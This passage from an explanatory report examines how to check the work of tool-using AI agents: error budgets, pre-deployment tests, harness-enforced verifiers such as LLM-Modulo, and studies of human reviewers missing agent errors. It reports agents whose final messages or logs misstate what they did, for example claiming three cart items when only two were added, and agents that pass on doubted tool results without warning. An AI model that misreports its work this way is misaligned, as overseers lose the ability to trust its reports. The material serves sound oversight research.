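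These figures somewhat overstate how much the agents left out. Each claim could match only one action, so "I ran the tests" counted as one test run even if the agent ran them ten times. The study also used only the last message of each session, and earlier messages may have covered earlier work. Even a good summary would leave out most of the files an agent opened.

The order in which the messages describe events is more worrying. Overall, it was no closer to the agent's plan than to its actual actions, but the more the actions departed from the plan, the closer the described order came to the plan. A developer who reads only the message may therefore be misled about the runs that most need checking.

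The study doesn't show how often the messages were false. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a language model to judge individual claims, then checked 99 of its verdicts by hand. The model had accepted 66 of those claims, but the human coding supported only 36, so they drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts.

Even a display that looks like a log can be wrong about what happened. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, a study by Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), an agent was filling an online shopping cart. Its log listed three added items, and the participant believed it, but the cart contained only two. When a call is supposed to change something, the reviewer should check the cart, account or database itself.

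The model's stated confidence doesn't help much either, since the small agents that Xuan and colleagues trained remained highly confident when they were wrong.

### An error budget

Reviewing every answer like this would take too long for an agent that produces hundreds a day. The developer can instead measure how often each step fails and improve the step that costs the most answers. Suppose tests give these rates:

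- The agent makes the call in 97% of the cases that need one.
- When it makes the call, the formalization is right 94% of the time.
- The tool never errs.
- When everything up to that point is right, the report is right 98% of the time.

The share of answers that have proper support is

0.97 × 0.94 × 1 × 0.98 = 0.894,

or about 89%. The steps don't have to be independent for this calculation, because each rate counts only the cases that got through the earlier steps.

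| Step | Success rate now | Supported answers if its errors halve | Supported answers if its errors disappear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Making the call | 97% | 90.7% | 92.1% |
| Formalization | 94% | 92.2% | 95.1% |
| Running the tool | 100% | 89.4% | 89.4% |
| Reporting the result | 98% | 90.3% | 91.2% |

Improving the formalization can help most because that step has the most errors to remove. But a gain of one percentage point at any of the three imperfect steps raises the total by about the same amount, so the developer should also consider how much work each improvement takes. If every task needs the tool, the harness can reject any answer that comes without a call. If the extra calls went as well as the others, this rule would raise the total to 92.1%, almost as high as halving the formalization errors would, and probably with far less work.

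A more precise calculator or a newer solver wouldn't help, because neither can make up for a call the model never made or correct a rule it reversed. Better data would help. Even if the program runs perfectly, a database that is right only 95% of the time lowers the share of answers with correct support to about 85%.

More than 89% of the answers may be true, since a model that skips a tool call sometimes gives the right answer from memory. The reviewer can't tell these answers from wrong ones without doing the lookup, so they shouldn't count as supported.

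The weakest step also differs between models. In Soni's results, GPT-5.4-Mini made the call in 85.8% of the cases that needed it and used the result properly in 92.2% of those, so eliminating skipped calls would help it more than eliminating misused results. Llama-3.1-8B made the call in 79.4% of the cases that needed it but used the result properly in only 59.6% of those, so eliminating misused results would help it more. Developers would do better to use rates from their own tasks than these benchmark rates.

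### Testing an agent before use

Four kinds of test cover most of the budget. The simplest is to run the same tasks with and without tools and compare the results task by task. Suppose an agent gets 160 of 200 tasks right without tools and 180 with them. The net gain of 20 may consist of 30 tasks that only the version with tools got right, minus 10 that only the version without them got right. The traces for those 10 are the ones to read first.

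The test also needs tasks that require no tool. Otherwise, an agent that always calls a tool will seem to have perfect judgement about when to call one.

In the third test, the harness replaces some correct tool results with wrong ones. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) describes such an experiment with web search, code execution and delegation to other language-model agents. The agents frequently adopted the false results, even on questions they answered correctly without tools. Sometimes a model doubted a result in its reasoning but still passed it on to the user without a warning, so the tester has to score what the user receives and give no credit for doubts that appear only in the trace.

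In that experiment, agents prompted to verify the results adopted fewer false ones and largely kept their accuracy when the results were correct. In Kraishan's earlier fault tests, an instruction to check each result had no measurable benefit, so the effect seems to depend on the wording, the model or the task. The test should also include surprising but correct results, because otherwise an agent could pass by rejecting everything unexpected.

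The fourth test is to repeat each task several times and compute pass^k, the chance that k attempts all succeed.

Even a clean record leaves room for failures that the test didn't happen to include. If an agent fails in a share p of cases, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

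After 300 cases without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. With one failure in 300 it is about 1.6%, and with two it is about 2.1%. To bring the bound down to 0.1%, an agent needs about 3,000 cases without a failure.

The cases must be independent. Running 30 tasks ten times each gives 300 runs, but if the agent does the same thing each time it repeats a task, they contain only as much information as 30 cases, and the bound is about 10%. The cases must also represent the real work. Testing the agent on 300 invoices in US dollars doesn't measure how it handles invoices in Canadian dollars. If the developer changes the model, the prompt or a schema, the old record no longer describes the agent in use.

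The upper bound on the failure rate also depends on how many failures the person marking the runs catches. If they catch only half, 300 runs with no recorded failures support a bound of about 2% instead of 1%.

### Who controls the check

In the ordinary loop, the model decides whether to call a checker and how to report its verdict. Some researchers want the harness to take over both decisions. In the LLM-Modulo design by Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, the check works like this:

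1. The model proposes a plan.
2. A set of critics examines it. Hard critics are programs that check correctness, such as whether each action is possible when its turn comes. Soft critics judge matters like style and can be language models.
3. If a hard critic rejects the plan, software passes the objections back to the model, which tries again.
4. The system returns a plan only when every hard critic has accepted it.

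With a plan validator as the critic, the system solved 82% of block-stacking puzzles within 15 rounds and 70% of logistics problems. When the researchers disguised the names of the actions and objects, it solved only about 10%. Most of the failures were puzzles for which the system found no valid plan, since any plan it returned had passed the validator.

These models are old, and current ones probably need fewer rounds. The guarantee doesn't depend on the model's ability, but it covers only the validator's description of the problem.

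Kong and colleagues propose a similar design called Proposer-Verifier-Solver, which mainly adds a solver that takes over if the model runs out of attempts. The system returns a result only when the verifier accepts the model's proposal or the solver produces an answer or a proof that none exists. If the verifier and solver are both sound, every answer the system returns satisfies the stated constraints, however bad the model is.

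The solver also makes this design more complete than LLM-Modulo, which may end without a plan, but the design only works for problems that a solver can handle. Kambhampati and colleagues chose critics over solvers because a critic only has to judge a finished proposal, and developers can combine several critics for problems that don't fit any one solver.

Kong and colleagues present LLM-Modulo as an example of what they oppose. They class it with Toolformer and ReAct as "ad-hoc tool-use", and say that Kambhampati and colleagues documented three failures:

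- "invocation hallucination", where the model answers without calling the tool
- "formulation errors", where it translates the problem wrongly
- "output override", where it discards a correct result

The 2024 paper doesn't use any of these terms, or the phrase "cannot autonomously self-verify", which Kong and colleagues attribute to it. It does argue that language models can't verify their own plans. It cites an experiment with graph colouring, where linked points must have different colours, in which GPT-4 was no better at checking solutions than at producing them. But it doesn't describe models bypassing the critics, and its design wouldn't let them.

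Kong and colleagues also call LLM-Modulo unidirectional, although its critic modules send the errors they find back to the model. The two papers therefore agree on the main point, that the model shouldn't be able to skip the check. Soni measured two of the three failures, skipped calls and ignored results, and the legal translation tests measured the third, formulation errors. So the case for a compulsory check doesn't depend on the faulty attribution.

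Some of Kong and colleagues' evidence from other fields is weaker than their Sudoku example. Their table of "certified" results includes a system that raised GPT-4's score on the HumanEval programming problems from 80% to 91% by having the model write tests and respond to failures. Passing tests that the model wrote doesn't certify that a program is correct.

The opposing view is that flexible tool use is enough, because a general agent can choose a solver for one request and a search engine for the next, and can take on tasks that nobody can fully specify. Kong and colleagues partly accept this and limit their position to tasks where someone can state the hard constraints, checking a solution takes much less work than finding one, and violations have serious consequences.

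A staff roster meets all three conditions. A program can quickly check that nobody works two shifts at once and that Ana works Monday only if Ben does. If the check is optional and the model skips it 3% of the time, independently each week, there is a 79% chance that at least one unchecked roster reaches the manager within a year (1 − 0.97⁵²). Making the check compulsory removes that risk with little effort. If the week's rules conflict, the solver can also identify the conflicting rules, whereas a model might present an invalid roster as its best attempt.

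The manager still has to approve the formal rules, because a compulsory check would enforce a reversed rule just as strictly as the right one. The only real advantage of flexible tool use here is in collecting the week's requests from emails and turning them into facts for the solver.

A research summary is harder to verify. Suppose a doctor asks what ten trials found about a sleeping pill. Software can check that each cited trial exists, that each quotation appears in its source and that the figures match. A summary could pass all these checks and still leave out the two trials in which the pill didn't work. Nobody can specify in advance everything that makes a summary fair, so a harness that withheld whatever it couldn't certify would give the doctor nothing.

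The harness should require the available checks on the summary and tell the doctor what they covered. For example, it could add, "All 14 quotations match their sources. No program checked which trials the summary leaves out." Kambhampati and colleagues describe something similar in space mission planning, where each critic can only certify that it has no objection from its own point of view. A single "verified" label would imply that much more had been checked.

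Many tasks fall between the roster and the summary. Chiatti and colleagues point out that a requirement can concern safety or timing as well as the correctness of the whole result. A company may not be able to specify everything an invoice agent should do, but it can still have the harness block any payment to an account that isn't in the supplier register. The agent can then use its other tools freely, as long as the model can't edit the register or bypass the block.

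### Whether people catch the remaining errors

A person still has to judge whatever these checks don't cover. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people do this. Thirty-six people who knew at least basic Python each completed six programming tasks with an agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's first version was wrong but passed the supplied checks. The instructions explained that these checks covered only basic functionality.

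In the first round, participants fixed the hidden defect in 10 of 36 tasks. They then saw their results, and in the second round they fixed 18 of 35. Either the feedback or practice could explain the improvement, because every participant had both. In 79% of the cases where participants missed a defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Programming skill seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though these groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, but some of the extra time must have gone into the repair.

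An obvious failure made participants more careful only briefly, if at all. When a task with a failed check came immediately before the hidden defect, they fixed the defect in 12 of 24 cases. When a correct task came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. The samples were small and the tasks also differed, but these results give little reason to expect occasional visible errors to keep reviewers alert.

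Results like these also weaken the evidence from pre-use tests. If a reviewer catches only 28% of failures, as participants did in the first round, finding no failures in 300 cases supports an upper bound of about 3.6% on the failure rate.

Showing people more of the trace doesn't reliably solve the problem. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gave 12 people three kinds of summary of an agent's work: a flowchart of its steps, a version built around citations, and a specification. Participants found the most errors with the specification and the fewest with the flowchart. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

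The researchers then built a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and tested it on 12 people. Participants found errors faster than with the original display, by 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy hardly improved (0.18 standard deviations). When they missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident that the agent was right. With so few participants, a modest gain in accuracy could easily have gone undetected, but the results don't support the idea that a clearer trace is enough for people to check an agent's work accurately.

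*AgentGUI* (2026) reports a better result. Eight people answered 93% of questions correctly with a new trace display, compared with 80% with an older one. But the questions tested whether they could find information in the trace, not whether they could notice the agent's mistakes. Part of the difference also came from a low score of 50% with the older display.

Citations have a similar weakness. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) reports that people trusted answers with one citation more than answers with none, but five citations raised trust no more than one did. People also trusted answers with random citations less than answers with valid ones. But higher trust helps only if the answer is right, and these ratings don't show whether citations helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

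*PaperTrail* (2026) tested a more detailed display, which links each claim in an answer about research papers to its evidence. The 26 participants reported trusting the language model less than they did with an ordinary display, but their reliance on its answers didn't fall significantly. A doctor reading the summary of sleeping-pill trials might become more sceptical of it and still use it in the same way.

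None of these studies tested formal proofs. With a formal proof, people would still have to check that the formal statement matches the claim, which even experienced reviewers can get wrong.

Visible tool use may by itself make people trust an agent too much. The results on citations and reasonable-looking processes suggest this, but no experiment here compared the same answer with and without a visible tool call, so the size of any effect is unknown. A company can at least measure how often its own reviewers catch errors by mixing some answers with known errors into their normal work.
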